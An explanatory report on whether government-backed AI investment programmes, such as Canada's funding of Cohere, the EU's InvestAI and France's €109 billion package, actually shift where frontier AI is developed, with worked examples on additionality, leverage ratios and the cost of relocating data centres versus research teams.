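# Public-private AI investment programmes and their effect on where frontier AI is developed

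## What is a public-private AI investment programme, and what counts as a shift?

A public-private AI investment programme is a government-backed package that combines public money with private investment to build AI computing capacity, models or companies. These programmes have multiplied since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026), a study of digital sovereignty, lists national AI efforts in thirteen European countries, nearly all of them public or public-private partnerships. Announced sums now run as high as €200 billion, for the European Union's InvestAI initiative. The London think tank Chatham House found several motives in national strategies, including security, economic growth, better public services and the protection of national languages and values. It is still disputed whether the money changes where the most capable AI systems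 are developed and where people work on their safety, or mostly pays for things that would have happened anyway.

Canada's support for Cohere, a Toronto company that makes language models for businesses, shows how such a package works. The spring 2024 federal budget earmarked C$2 billion for AI computing. In December the government set up the AI Compute Challenge, a C$700 million programme within that sum, "to crowd in private capital", according to the Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024). The first C$240 million was for Cohere. The accompanying press release, the Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024), claimed that this money would enable Cohere to raise enough private capital to induce its partners to build a multi-billion-dollar data centre in Canada.

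The contract came three months later, on 10 March 2025, and runs until April 2049, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register. The register describes the money as "partially conditionally repayable", so part of it is a grant and part is closer to a loan. The C$240 million is a maximum and covers a third of the C$725 million project, according to the Government of Canada (2025).

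The project consists of buying computing time. Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere's $725M Canadian AI compute plan*, reported that Cohere would be the large first customer of a data centre that the New Jersey company CoreWeave was building. Cohere had trained its models on American infrastructure because it could not get enough computing power in Canada, and a senior official expected the new site to move some of that work there. Canadian data centre operators complained that federal money would help a foreign rival expand. Other investors paid for the building. Shih (2025), in *CPP Investments, Deutsche Bank provide financing for JV*, described a 54-megawatt project in Cambridge, Ontario, with funding from the manager of Canada's national pension fund and a German bank. Baxtel, a commercial directory of data centres, lists the site as operational and Cohere as a customer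 in its *CoreWeave* entry.

So Canadian public money went, or will go, through a Canadian company to an American one for the use of machines in Ontario. The register lists the value of the agreement but not the payments made so far. It is often hard to tell how much these programmes have actually spent, because a minister may have announced a sum that no legislature has yet appropriated (voted for the purpose), or the government may not yet have spent what was appropriated.

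The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a catalogue from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), classifies projects by stage as announced, in procurement, in development or operational, and warns that announced projects may never materialise. To be included, a project needs both a material contribution from the state and a documented instrument, such as a contract or an official strategy that names it. Press releases about "strategic partnerships" do not qualify on their own.

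### What frontier development needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. To train such a model, a developer feeds a huge body of text, code and images through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters, many billions of numbers, until its predictions improve. The processing power for training and running models is called compute, and it comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs. One GPU in use for one hour is a GPU hour. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. A common rule of thumb is

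FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each GPU manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that comes to about 4 million GPU hours, or 17 days on 10,000 GPUs. Frontier runs are a good deal larger than this, and the final run is only part of the bill, since developers also need compute for experiments, for later rounds of training and for serving customers.

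All of this takes electricity. If each GPU needs roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a 54-megawatt site like the one in Cambridge could power about 27,000 to 36,000 GPUs. The planned 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster in Abu Dhabi would have more than eighteen times the power capacity. Developers also need training data, researchers who know how to keep a large training run from failing, and investors willing to pay before any revenue arrives. Only a handful of countries have the compute, data, talent and capital together, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability.

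In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them, are Chinese and some months behind. A ministry that wants a model in its national language can adapt an open-weight model, which is cheaper than paying for one trained from scratch. Both kinds tend to be called "national models", so CNAS records for every entry whether the project trained new parameters or adapted existing ones, and whose parameters it adapted.

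Many programmes do not aim at the frontier in the first place. Their label is sovereign AI: computing capacity, models or data that a state backs in order to depend less on foreign suppliers. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and write it as a weighted sum,

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

where D, C, M and N stand for a country's control over data, compute, models and norms (its own languages, values and priorities), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights are political choices. Spending on each pillar has diminishing returns; for compute, C = 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent and a is how much capacity each unit of money yields. Control over models also depends on the product of D and C, so a country that builds data centres and neglects data gains little there. Nothing in the formula measures distance from the frontier. A country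 could score close to 1 with models that are two years out of date, and for some purposes, such as keeping medical records under domestic law, that may be good enough. Chatham House concluded that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier.

### What a state can offer

The main instruments differ in who loses if the project fails.

| Instrument | What the state does | Who bears the risk |
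|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays part of a project's cost | The state loses its share if the project fails and has no claim on profits if it succeeds |
| Subsidised compute | Pays part of a user's computing bill | State and user share the cost of work that comes to nothing; the provider gets paid either way |
| Advance purchase of compute time | Commits to buy GPU hours before the machines exist, or funds a company that does | The buyer, if prices fall or demand disappears; the builder, if construction goes wrong |
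| Equity | Buys shares in a company | The state, alongside other shareholders, in loss and in gain |
| Loans and guarantees | Lends, or promises to repay a lender if the borrower cannot | The state, if the borrower defaults |
| Procurement | Buys AI products or services for its own use | The supplier, until it delivers; the state, if the product proves poor |
| Non-cash help | Provides land, power connections or visas | The company bears the commercial risk; the public bears indirect costs, such as grid upgrades |

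Real packages combine these types of support. In the 2025 Cohere deal, Canada backed Cohere's advance purchase of compute time with a partly repayable grant. The purchase helps the builder, CoreWeave, because lenders are more willing to finance a data centre that already has a large customer under contract. If Cohere failed, Canada could lose whatever Cohere had not repaid, while CoreWeave would still have a site to offer other customers.

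An equity investment followed in October 2026, when Canada promised up to C$1.6 billion for shares in Cohere, to be paid in stages, with regular reports on whether the company keeps its commitments (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). Some states invest in young companies through a government venture fund, which uses public money to buy shares directly or through other funds.

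### Five things that can move

A shift is a change in a country's share of the world's frontier work, relative to the share it would have had without the programme. Growth alone is not enough, because a country that doubles its computing capacity while everyone else triples theirs ends up with a smaller share. "Where AI is developed" can refer to five separate things, so it also matters which of them is supposed to move.

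A shift in the location of data centres is the easiest kind to check, but location does not determine who controls them. McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, reported that Canada's AI Compute Access Fund now pays up to 80 per cent of a company's eligible computing costs if the provider is Canadian in ownership and control, and up to 50 per cent if it is the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign firm. In the fund's first phase, both kinds of provider qualified for the same 67 per cent. The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, pointed out that even the stricter rule leaves a gap. The American CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data from companies within reach of US courts. Because its reach depends on a company's links to the United States and its control of the records, it can cover a Canadian-owned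 firm with American operations.

Training runs need to be considered separately from data centres, since a data centre may only run finished models for customers. Training runs are also far easier to move than buildings, because a company can take its next run abroad by signing a different cloud contract. The Canadian money was meant to help Cohere train "some of" its models in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*.

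A company's headquarters, place of incorporation and shareholders can also be in different countries. Cohere is headquartered and incorporated in Canada, but the lead investor in its latest financing round is the German retail group Schwarz, and the other participants include the American chip designer Nvidia.

A country's companies can grow even as researchers leave, and keeping researchers does not guarantee that companies will grow. For example, Forster (2026) observed in *Canada's place at the AI frontier* that Canadian research shaped the AI industry, whose biggest developers grew up elsewhere. Most researchers at a frontier developer do capability work, which is research and engineering meant to make models more capable.

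The fifth is safety work, which is research, testing and evaluation meant to find or reduce the dangers of AI models. It can be located where capability work is, because access to an unreleased model is easiest inside the company that built it, but it can also be done at a university or government institute in a country with no frontier developer.

Cohere's published commitments in return for the C$1.6 billion touch on most of these. By 2030, the company must create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada. It must also keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters, invest in Canadian research partnerships and continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. None of the commitments specifies where Cohere must train its models or how capable they must be.

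The five can be in different countries, as they are for Google DeepMind. The laboratory has its headquarters in London, where researchers do frontier work on Gemini, Google's family of models, as well as safety research. Google, an American company, has owned it since 2014. Britain is therefore one of the few places where frontier development happens when judged by the location of researchers and safety work, but not when judged by ownership. Google decides which of its data centres to use for training runs, and most of them are in the United States. A British programme that attracted another thousand DeepMind researchers to London would shift where frontier researchers work without changing who owns the laboratory.

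### Additionality and the missing comparison

Whichever outcome is at issue, the effect of a programme is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, what would have happened without it. The investment or activity that happens only because of the programme is its additionality. For investment, it can be put as a ratio:

additionality = (investment with the programme − investment without it) ÷ public money

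Investment here includes the public money itself, so a result of 1 means that total investment rose by exactly what the state put in. A result above 1 means crowding in, where public money drew in private money that would not otherwise have come. A result below 1 means crowding out, where public money replaced private money that would have come anyway. At 0, public money replaced an equal amount of private money, and total investment did not change.

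Governments usually publish a different number, the leverage ratio:

leverage ratio = total announced investment ÷ public money

The leverage ratio for the first Cohere deal is 725 ÷ 240, or about 3. It can be calculated from a press release, but treating it as the effect of the public money assumes that none of the private investment would have happened otherwise. To get additionality, assuming all the announced investment takes place, divide the investment that would have happened anyway by the public money and subtract the result from the leverage ratio. Additionality therefore can't exceed the leverage ratio. The leverage ratio is also easy to inflate. It would be higher if we counted CoreWeave's whole multi-billion-dollar data centre instead of Cohere's C$725 million project, even though actual investment would be the same.

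Additionality is also hard to measure precisely. A loan that the borrower repays costs the state less than its face value, so the denominator, public cost, is debatable. The numerator, added investment, depends on whether one counts investment in one country or worldwide. If Cohere would have bought the same amount of compute in the United States without Canadian support, additionality would be high for Canada and zero for the world, even though training runs had moved. A subsidy may also add investment without shifting any frontier development, for example if it leads to a new data centre that only serves chatbot users.

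A harder problem is that nobody can observe what Cohere would have done without the C$240 million. Its executives are best placed to know, but they have an obvious interest in calling the money decisive, as do the officials who approved it. *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) quotes Adam Chambers, a Conservative member of parliament, on the government's later share purchase, part of a round that aimed to raise C$7 billion in total: "So what's the gap the government was trying to fill in this case?" Chambers reasoned that terms good enough for investors should have attracted enough private capital without the state. His challenge is fair, but it doesn't prove that the state's money was unnecessary, since private investors may have committed theirs partly because the state was coming in. The state body that negotiated the purchase declined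 to disclose the terms the government had agreed to.

Comparing companies that received money with companies that did not is of limited use in measuring a programme's effect, because governments tend to pick firms that already look strong, and those firms would probably have grown faster anyway. Private spending on AI has also risen sharply in many countries at once, so an increase after a programme begins may be unrelated to it. Frontier developers are especially hard to compare because there are so few of them. An official told Hemmadi that the government chose Cohere because it was the only Canadian AI firm large enough to justify a new data centre on its own, so no similar Canadian company went without the money.

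## How much of the money is public?

The amount of public money in the largest programmes is mostly not on record. Two of the best-known totals, the EU's €200 billion and France's €109 billion, date from the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Both consist mainly of promises by investors, and both include previously promised money.

### The EU's €200 billion

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented InvestAI as a €150 billion private pledge that she offered to "top up" by €50 billion. The pledge had come the day before from the European AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors that then had more than 60 members, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French model developer Mistral AI. Fortune (2025) reported that international investors had "earmarked" the €150 billion for AI opportunities in Europe over five years. On these figures,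 a quarter of InvestAI is public, and the leverage ratio is 4.

The best-known part of InvestAI is a €20 billion fund for four or five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even this fund is only partly public. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes a fund whose layers carry different levels of risk, in which the EU budget would "derisk" other partners' investment by taking on some of the risk that private investors do not want. The Commission's first contribution was to come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe, which funds research, and Digital Europe, which funds digital infrastructure and skills.

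Warso and Keseru (2026), in *From Frameworks to Factories*, found a legal commitment for €4.12 billion of the announced €200 billion, or about 2 per cent, in a regulation of January 2026. Even that overstates the commitment to InvestAI, because €4.12 billion is the ceiling for the EU's entire contribution to EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU, its member states and industry buy and run supercomputers. The 2021 version of the regulation already allowed up to €3.08 billion, so the new version adds only about €1 billion. The EU can pay at most 17 per cent of the capital cost of a gigafactory, and member states and private partners must provide the rest. In April 2026 the gigafactory fund still had no final structure and had raised no private capital.

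So far, the EU has built under an older and smaller programme, the AI Factories, which are publicly funded supercomputers with support services for companies and researchers. The Commission aims for the EU, member states and private partners to invest up to €10 billion in total in supercomputers and AI Factories between 2021 and 2027. When it launched InvestAI, it predicted that this sum would unlock "over ten times more private investment", without saying how it had arrived at the multiple.

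The €150 billion is even harder to check. By May 2026 the Champions Initiative had grown to over 110 organisations, and neither they nor the Commission had published details of how they would distribute the money. The participants decide which investments count towards the pledge, and no auditor separates these from ordinary business. In their pledge letter, they also urge the EU to suspend parts of the AI Act, its main AI law, for two years. Warso and Keseru read the letter as making the money conditional on lighter regulation.

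In an earlier Open Future article, *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race*, Warso wondered whether the €150 billion pledge was largely capital already moving into European AI. Venture funding for AI companies in Europe was a little over $10 billion in 2024 and has since reached about $17.5 billion a year. If it stayed at that level for five years, it would total almost $90 billion, about half of the pledge, and ordinary data-centre construction would add to that. Investors could probably meet most of the pledge with investments they had already planned.

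Other EU figures grow by similar steps. The European Tech Champions Initiative is a government venture fund that invests through other funds, and AI is one of several sectors it covers. For its second round, the European Investment Bank Group, the EU's public lender, has committed €1.25 billion of its own money, with a target of €15 billion in further capital. The group projects that total investment will reach up to €80 billion, 64 times its own commitment, once the underlying funds and their co-investors add their share.

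Nobody can say how much of the EU's ordinary spending goes to AI either, because the EU has no common label for AI spending. The European Court of Auditors recommended one in 2024, but the Commission declined, citing cost and administrative burden. Without a label, the same money can easily be announced twice. In 2018 the Commission set a target of at least €1 billion a year for AI, mainly from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. Years later it announced the same amount, from the same programmes, as a new milestone. The headline figures also keep rising. Open Future's *From frameworks to factories*, the web introduction to Warso and Keseru's report, mentions a further €100 billion in the EU's "tech sovereignty package".

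### France's €109 billion

President Emmanuel Macron announced the €109 billion French package as the summit opened and described all of it as private investment, according to Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros*. The largest part was financing from the United Arab Emirates, which might reach €50 billion in the coming years and would include a 1-gigawatt data centre. The Canadian investment firm Brookfield intended to spend €20 billion. Smaller pledges listed by Verdict included up to €6 billion from the American data-centre owner Digital Realty and an initial $5 billion from the asset manager Apollo for AI-related energy projects. Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance* also listed €3 billion from the French telecoms group Iliad, and described the package as a response to OpenAI's Stargate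 data-centre project.

"Private" is an imprecise label for the Emirati part of France's private package. One backer, MGX, is an investment company that Abu Dhabi's state-owned fund Mubadala helped to found. If the Emirates pay the full €50 billion through such bodies, about 46 per cent of the package will be public money from another state.

Some of the rest had been announced before. Amazon's €1.2 billion repeated a pledge from the previous May, part of a €6 billion plan running to 2031, according to iTiger's *Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit*, a repost of a Reuters list. The French state's own spending was much smaller. Business France's *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), a brochure the government published for the summit, puts investment in AI research and technology since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. That is a little over 2 per cent of €109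 billion, spread over about seven years.

France has since announced much more investment. *Choose France 2026* (Nachez) puts the total at the Choose France investment summit in June 2026 at €93 billion, of which €45 billion was a firm contractual commitment by the Japanese group SoftBank and the rest was conditional maximums and multi-year plans. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) gives a total of more than €110 billion for the same summit, and reports warnings from officials and investors that grid limits and permits could delay the projects. The two totals differ by at least €17 billion, which suggests that such figures are imprecise.

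A second Choose France event followed in November, with €42.5 billion of investment announced across all sectors. Only €14.9 billion of that was for new projects, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026). The largest data-centre project in the government's list was a €3 billion joint venture between the telecoms company Orange and the asset manager Morrison, which will build on Orange's existing sites. The list also included a €110 million data centre in Normandy, but gave no computing capacity or opening date for it.

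These totals are for promised investment, and construction is harder to track. At Fouju, south-east of Paris, MGX plans a campus of up to 1.4 gigawatts with Mistral, Nvidia and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. In late November 2026 the project faced six legal challenges from environmental groups, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026), an automated summary of a Le Monde article. Through Bpifrance, French public money is also going into at least one project of the kind that Macron had called private.

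If the data centres are built, most will serve foreign companies. A National Assembly inquiry found that non-European firms account for more than 90 per cent of the electrical power reserved for data-centre projects in France (Kloetzli, *Data centers en France*, 2026). France could therefore host a large share of the data centres without having much control over how they are used.

### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

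The *Sovereign AI Index*, a CNAS catalogue, allows comparison across countries. It includes only projects that receive a material contribution from the state, have an explicit link to national strategic interests, and build up domestic compute, models or data. Much of France's €109 billion would not qualify because it comes from commercial investors. The index leaves out the United States and China and covers how other countries are responding to their lead.

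CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries as of June 2026, up from one in January 2023. Forty per cent of the countries have only one project, and India has the most, with 11. Infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, accounts for 59 per cent of all projects and 80 per cent of the 41 that governments added in the first half of 2026.

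The money is far more concentrated by country than the projects are. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* attributes about 90 per cent of disclosed investment to ten countries, and nearly two-thirds to the UAE and Japan alone. Outside the top group, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

A single entry can distort such totals. The University of Cape Town has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million for a shared computing centre, while CNAS gives the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud a budget of $3.54 billion. The Abu Dhabi figure seems too high for the cloud alone. The cloud has "more than 4,000" Nvidia GPUs, and $3.54 billion for 4,000 GPUs would be $885,000 each, many times what such a chip costs even with its share of the building and power supply. Presumably the budget also covers a good deal of other government computing. CNAS found no disclosed budget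 for A.X K1, a language model from South Korea's SK Telecom, so the model is counted as a Korean project but is missing from the Korean total.

CNAS warns that its totals mix government intentions, signed contracts, appropriated budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents do not consistently separate them. Sources can also disagree about how far along a project is. Warso and Keseru describe all 19 of the EU's AI Factories as operational, while CNAS lists one of them, a $97 million centre for health research in Galicia, Spain, as still in development. The UAE and Japan clearly lead in disclosed sums, but not necessarily in spending.

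Much of the money also buys foreign technology. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. American companies also supply servers or cloud platforms to most infrastructure projects.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since CNAS first published the index in April 2026. This rise may overstate how independent the projects have become, because a list of partners can leave out the chip supplier. SK Telecom's consortium for A.X K1 has only Korean members, but SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia GPUs that it bought itself. In CNAS's view, a national data centre built to escape American cloud companies "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S.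 tech stack to another".

### Public and private sums side by side

Most of these public sums are small compared with private investment. Large American cloud companies invested over $300 billion in data centres and other computing infrastructure in 2025 (Bego, 2026). At that rate, they spend as much as the EU's €4.12 billion ceiling in about six days. In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion in a single share offering, the Associated Press reported. That is more than the €50 billion that von der Leyen promised as the public part of InvestAI.

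The United States shows the same imbalance, though its size is hard to measure precisely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares $20.4 billion of federal AI spending from 2013 to 2024 with $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 alone. Federal spending in 2024 was about $5.9 billion, so private investment in 2025 was nearly 50 times as large as federal spending the year before. The federal total covers only grants, contracts and a more flexible kind of agreement that agencies use for research and prototypes. It excludes tax relief and other support given without an award.

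For Europe, Stanford HAI counted $3.7 billion in public AI contracts over the same twelve years, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. These numbers are not comparable with the American ones because they omit grants, which make up more than three-quarters of the US total, and some record the maximum value of a contract instead of the amount paid. The €2.5 billion in the French government's brochure covers a shorter period but is eight or nine times Stanford HAI's figure for France, because the brochure counts research and technology investment in general, while Stanford HAI counts only contracts that it could identify as AI-related.

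Measuring computing capacity avoids some of these accounting problems because it counts only supercomputers that exist. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that the public share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to under 20 per cent in 2025. The share fell because companies built much more capacity, though governments kept building too. Stanford HAI, using Epoch's data, found that the number of public or public-private AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, when North America had 41 and China 85.

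The table below puts the sums next to one another. Its status column matters as much as the amounts.

| Programme | Public money | Private money | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: InvestAI | €50 billion announced; €4.12 billion in law, for all of EuroHPC | €150 billion pledged | Five years from 2025 for the private part | No final structure or private capital for the gigafactory fund in April 2026 |
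| EU: supercomputers and AI Factories | Most of up to €10 billion, from the EU and member states | The rest of the €10 billion | 2021–27 | 19 sites, at least one still in development in mid-2026 |
| France: February 2025 package | No French sum announced; up to €50 billion from the UAE, partly through state-backed investors | The rest of the €109 billion | "Coming years" | Mostly intentions; no firm total |
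| France: Choose France, June 2026 | Not stated | €93 billion by one count, over €110 billion by another | Several years | €45 billion firm, from SoftBank |
| Canada: computing time for Cohere | Up to C$240 million | C$485 million | 2025–49 | Contract in force; payments not public |
| Canada: shares in Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | About C$5.4 billion sought | In stages from October 2026 | Announced |
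| UAE: Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | $3.54 billion budget, perhaps for more than the cloud | Not disclosed | From November 2025 | Operational |
| US: federal AI grants and contracts | $20.4 billion | $285.9 billion of private AI investment, in 2025 alone | 2013–24 for the public part | Legally committed in awards |

Adding up the columns would be misleading because pledges are not payments and several projects may appear under more than one heading. The amounts can still show which programmes are too small to fund a frontier training run, such as a $4.2 million grant in Cape Town. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips could be large enough, since it would take less than two days to complete the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP run that would take 17 days on 10,000 GPUs. But even if a programme's budget is large enough, a frontier developer may not use the machines, or might have trained its models in the same place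 without the programme.

Public money can matter even when it is a small share of the total. Canada pays a third of the cost of Cohere's computing project. If CoreWeave's Ontario site depended on that money, C$240 million brought about a project worth several times as much. If CoreWeave would have built there anyway, the money mainly made Cohere's computing cheaper.

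## By what routes could state money move frontier development?

Economists usually justify public funding for research by pointing to market failure, in which private investors acting in their own interest spend less than would be best for society. Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, in *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, attribute this underinvestment to knowledge spillovers and financing frictions, and argue that both are severe in AI. Both explanations are plausible for research in general, but they are weaker grounds for paying a frontier developer. Even a real market failure in research is no reason to do the research in one country rather than another.

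### Knowledge spillovers

A company that pays for research cannot keep all of the benefit, because others learn from its results. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, estimated this effect among listed American companies with data up to 2015. A competitor's research can help a firm by providing new ideas and hurt it by taking its customers, so they separated the two effects by measuring how closely companies' patents overlapped and how closely their products did. They found that the help outweighed the harm, and that extra research earned a return of about 14 per cent for the company that paid for it and 58 per cent for society. A company whose capital costs 15 per cent a year would therefore turn down a project with these returns.

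Other estimates of returns are also high. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) puts the return on the US government's non-defence research since the Second World War at 140 to 210 per cent. ITIF (2020), a Washington technology think tank, reported a low-end estimate of four dollars in social benefits for every dollar invested in innovation.

Frontier AI probably has large spillovers too. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The best open-weight developers are some months behind the leaders, which suggests that competitors pick up much of this knowledge. But frontier developers also sell similar products to the same customers, and Lucking and colleagues warn that companies can spend too much on research, in an "arms race", when its main effect is to take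 customers from rivals. Their data predate today's frontier models, so the 58 per cent figure doesn't show which effect is larger for frontier developers.

Spillovers also cross borders. If the 44 percentage points the investing company does not capture spread around the world in proportion to national income, a country with 2 per cent of the world economy would get back less than one point. Its government would be paying mostly to benefit other countries, which is a poor case for a national programme. The national case depends on spillovers that stay local, for example when researchers change jobs within a city. Lucking and colleagues cite some evidence for these, from a study that found geographical closeness matters in its own right.

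### Financing frictions

Good projects can also go without funding because investors cannot judge them. An inventor who explains an idea in full risks having it copied, and a young company has little collateral to offer lenders. Liu and colleagues add that AI needs a lot of money up front for hardware and staff, and that most of the rewards go to whoever has the best product, so a developer can spend heavily and earn almost nothing.

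This friction is hard to see among the leaders. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720–740 billion for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The market research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026, before its share offering. The friction could become more visible, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at the five largest American cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would leave them more dependent on lenders.

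The friction is more plausible for a developer in Toronto or Paris, but low investment there has two possible explanations that look the same from outside. Investors may be overlooking a good company because it is far away and hard to assess, and public money would then correct their mistake. Or they may have assessed the company and concluded that it will not catch up, in which case there is no market failure and the state is making an investment that they rejected.

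### A rule for location

A programme meant to shift frontier development also has to overcome whatever keeps the work where it is. A developer will move an activity if

subsidy > extra cost of the new site + loss from distance

where the loss from distance is what the company gives up by being farther from researchers, capital and customers.

The table applies the rule separately to a data centre with 100,000 GPUs and to a team of 200 researchers. Both cases cover five years and assume a subsidy of 17 per cent, the most the EU may pay towards the capital cost of a gigafactory. The building cost is derived from the estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour at the old site and 16 cents at the new one, roughly the gap between American and European industrial prices. The figures for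 the research team are invented, but their proportions are realistic.

| Over five years | Data centre | Research team |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the activity | $4.7 billion to build | $2 billion in pay and support |
| Subsidy of 17 per cent | $800 million | $340 million |
| Extra cost of the new site | $350 million for electricity | $100 million saved on offices and support staff |
| Loss from distance | $50 million for network links and travel | $600 million in lost output |
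| Subsidy minus costs | $400 million gain, so it moves | $160 million loss, so it stays |

A company loses little by moving a data centre, because researchers can use it from another continent. It can lose more by moving a research team away from its colleagues, because researchers who become less effective also make worse use of the machines they direct. If the 200 researchers direct $4 billion of computing over the five years, and working apart from their colleagues makes them 10 per cent less effective, the company loses 10 per cent of the $6 billion it spends on people and machines together, or $600 million. The 10 per cent is a guess, and at 5 per cent the team would move too. The same loss can help a country keep researchers it already has, such as Google DeepMind's in London, because moving them away would be expensive.

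Waiting for electricity can cost a data centre more than the subsidy is worth. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, price each hour that a GPU waits for power at $2.40, the market rent for an Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate, 100,000 idle GPUs cost $175 million a month, and a five-month delay would use up the $800 million subsidy. This is an upper estimate, since a company could install the chips elsewhere in the meantime. They also compared ways of powering sites across the continental United States. Solar panels with batteries were rarely the cheapest source per kilowatt-hour, but they became the cheapest choice in 85 per cent of locations once lost computing time was included, because companies can build them in about two years.

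The wait for a grid connection varies greatly between countries. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, cite five to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centres, and more than ten years in the United Kingdom. They modelled what would happen if companies built data centres where power was plentiful and sent computing work there by fibre-optic cable. In their model, more than 95 per cent of the data centres that would otherwise still be waiting in 2030 could open, with Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula as the preferred locations. Nearness to users also seems to matter less than it did. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) found that AI data centres now form clusters, whereas older ones spread out to be near their users. A government with spare power and quick permits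 may therefore attract data centres while spending little or no money, but it will not attract researchers that way.

### Where public money can add something

The clearest route is for the state to pay fixed costs that private investors will not. Suppose the $4.7 billion data centre would earn $4.3 billion in today's money. Investors would not build it on their own, but a $500 million grant would make it worthwhile. If they expected it to earn $5 billion, they would build it without the grant, and if they expected $3 billion, the grant would be too small. Grants therefore affect only projects that fall just short of breaking even, and officials have to find these without knowing what investors really expect.

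Grants sometimes go to such projects. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared companies that narrowly won a research grant from the US Department of Energy with companies that narrowly missed one. A first grant, usually about $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, and the effect was stronger for companies that were short of money. A second grant of $1 million, for which winners could apply, had almost no measurable effect. These were small energy companies, so the amounts do not carry over to AI, but the pattern gives some reason to doubt programmes that choose a national champion because it is already large.

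Winning a grant might also signal quality to investors who cannot judge the technology themselves. Howell tested this explanation and found it unlikely. The companies seem to have gained from the money itself. A signal should matter even less for a well-known developer that large investors can examine directly. The next section takes up the separate statistical question of whether private investors follow the state into AI companies.

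Guaranteed demand helps developers of computing capacity borrow money, as in Cohere's deal with CoreWeave. The state can be the guaranteed customer or pay for one. The guarantee has to last long enough to repay the loan, but AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. If the contract outlasts the chips' useful life, the buyer has to keep using old chips or pay for new ones.

Building skills is the slowest route, but its effects may last longest. *Sovereign by necessity?* lists the frontier laboratories' accumulated know-how among the things that money alone does not buy. People acquire it by working on large training runs, and they can take it to another employer. Once enough of them live in one place, the next company that considers moving there loses less by being far from established AI centres, so a temporary subsidy could have a permanent effect. Public research money also seems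 to affect what researchers do next. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary by Howell of her own work, reports that when federal funding fell at 22 American universities, the affected researchers became about half as likely to found a high-tech company. But skilled people can also leave, and researchers may take jobs abroad if the country that trained them doesn't give them large computers to work on.

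### Where it adds nothing

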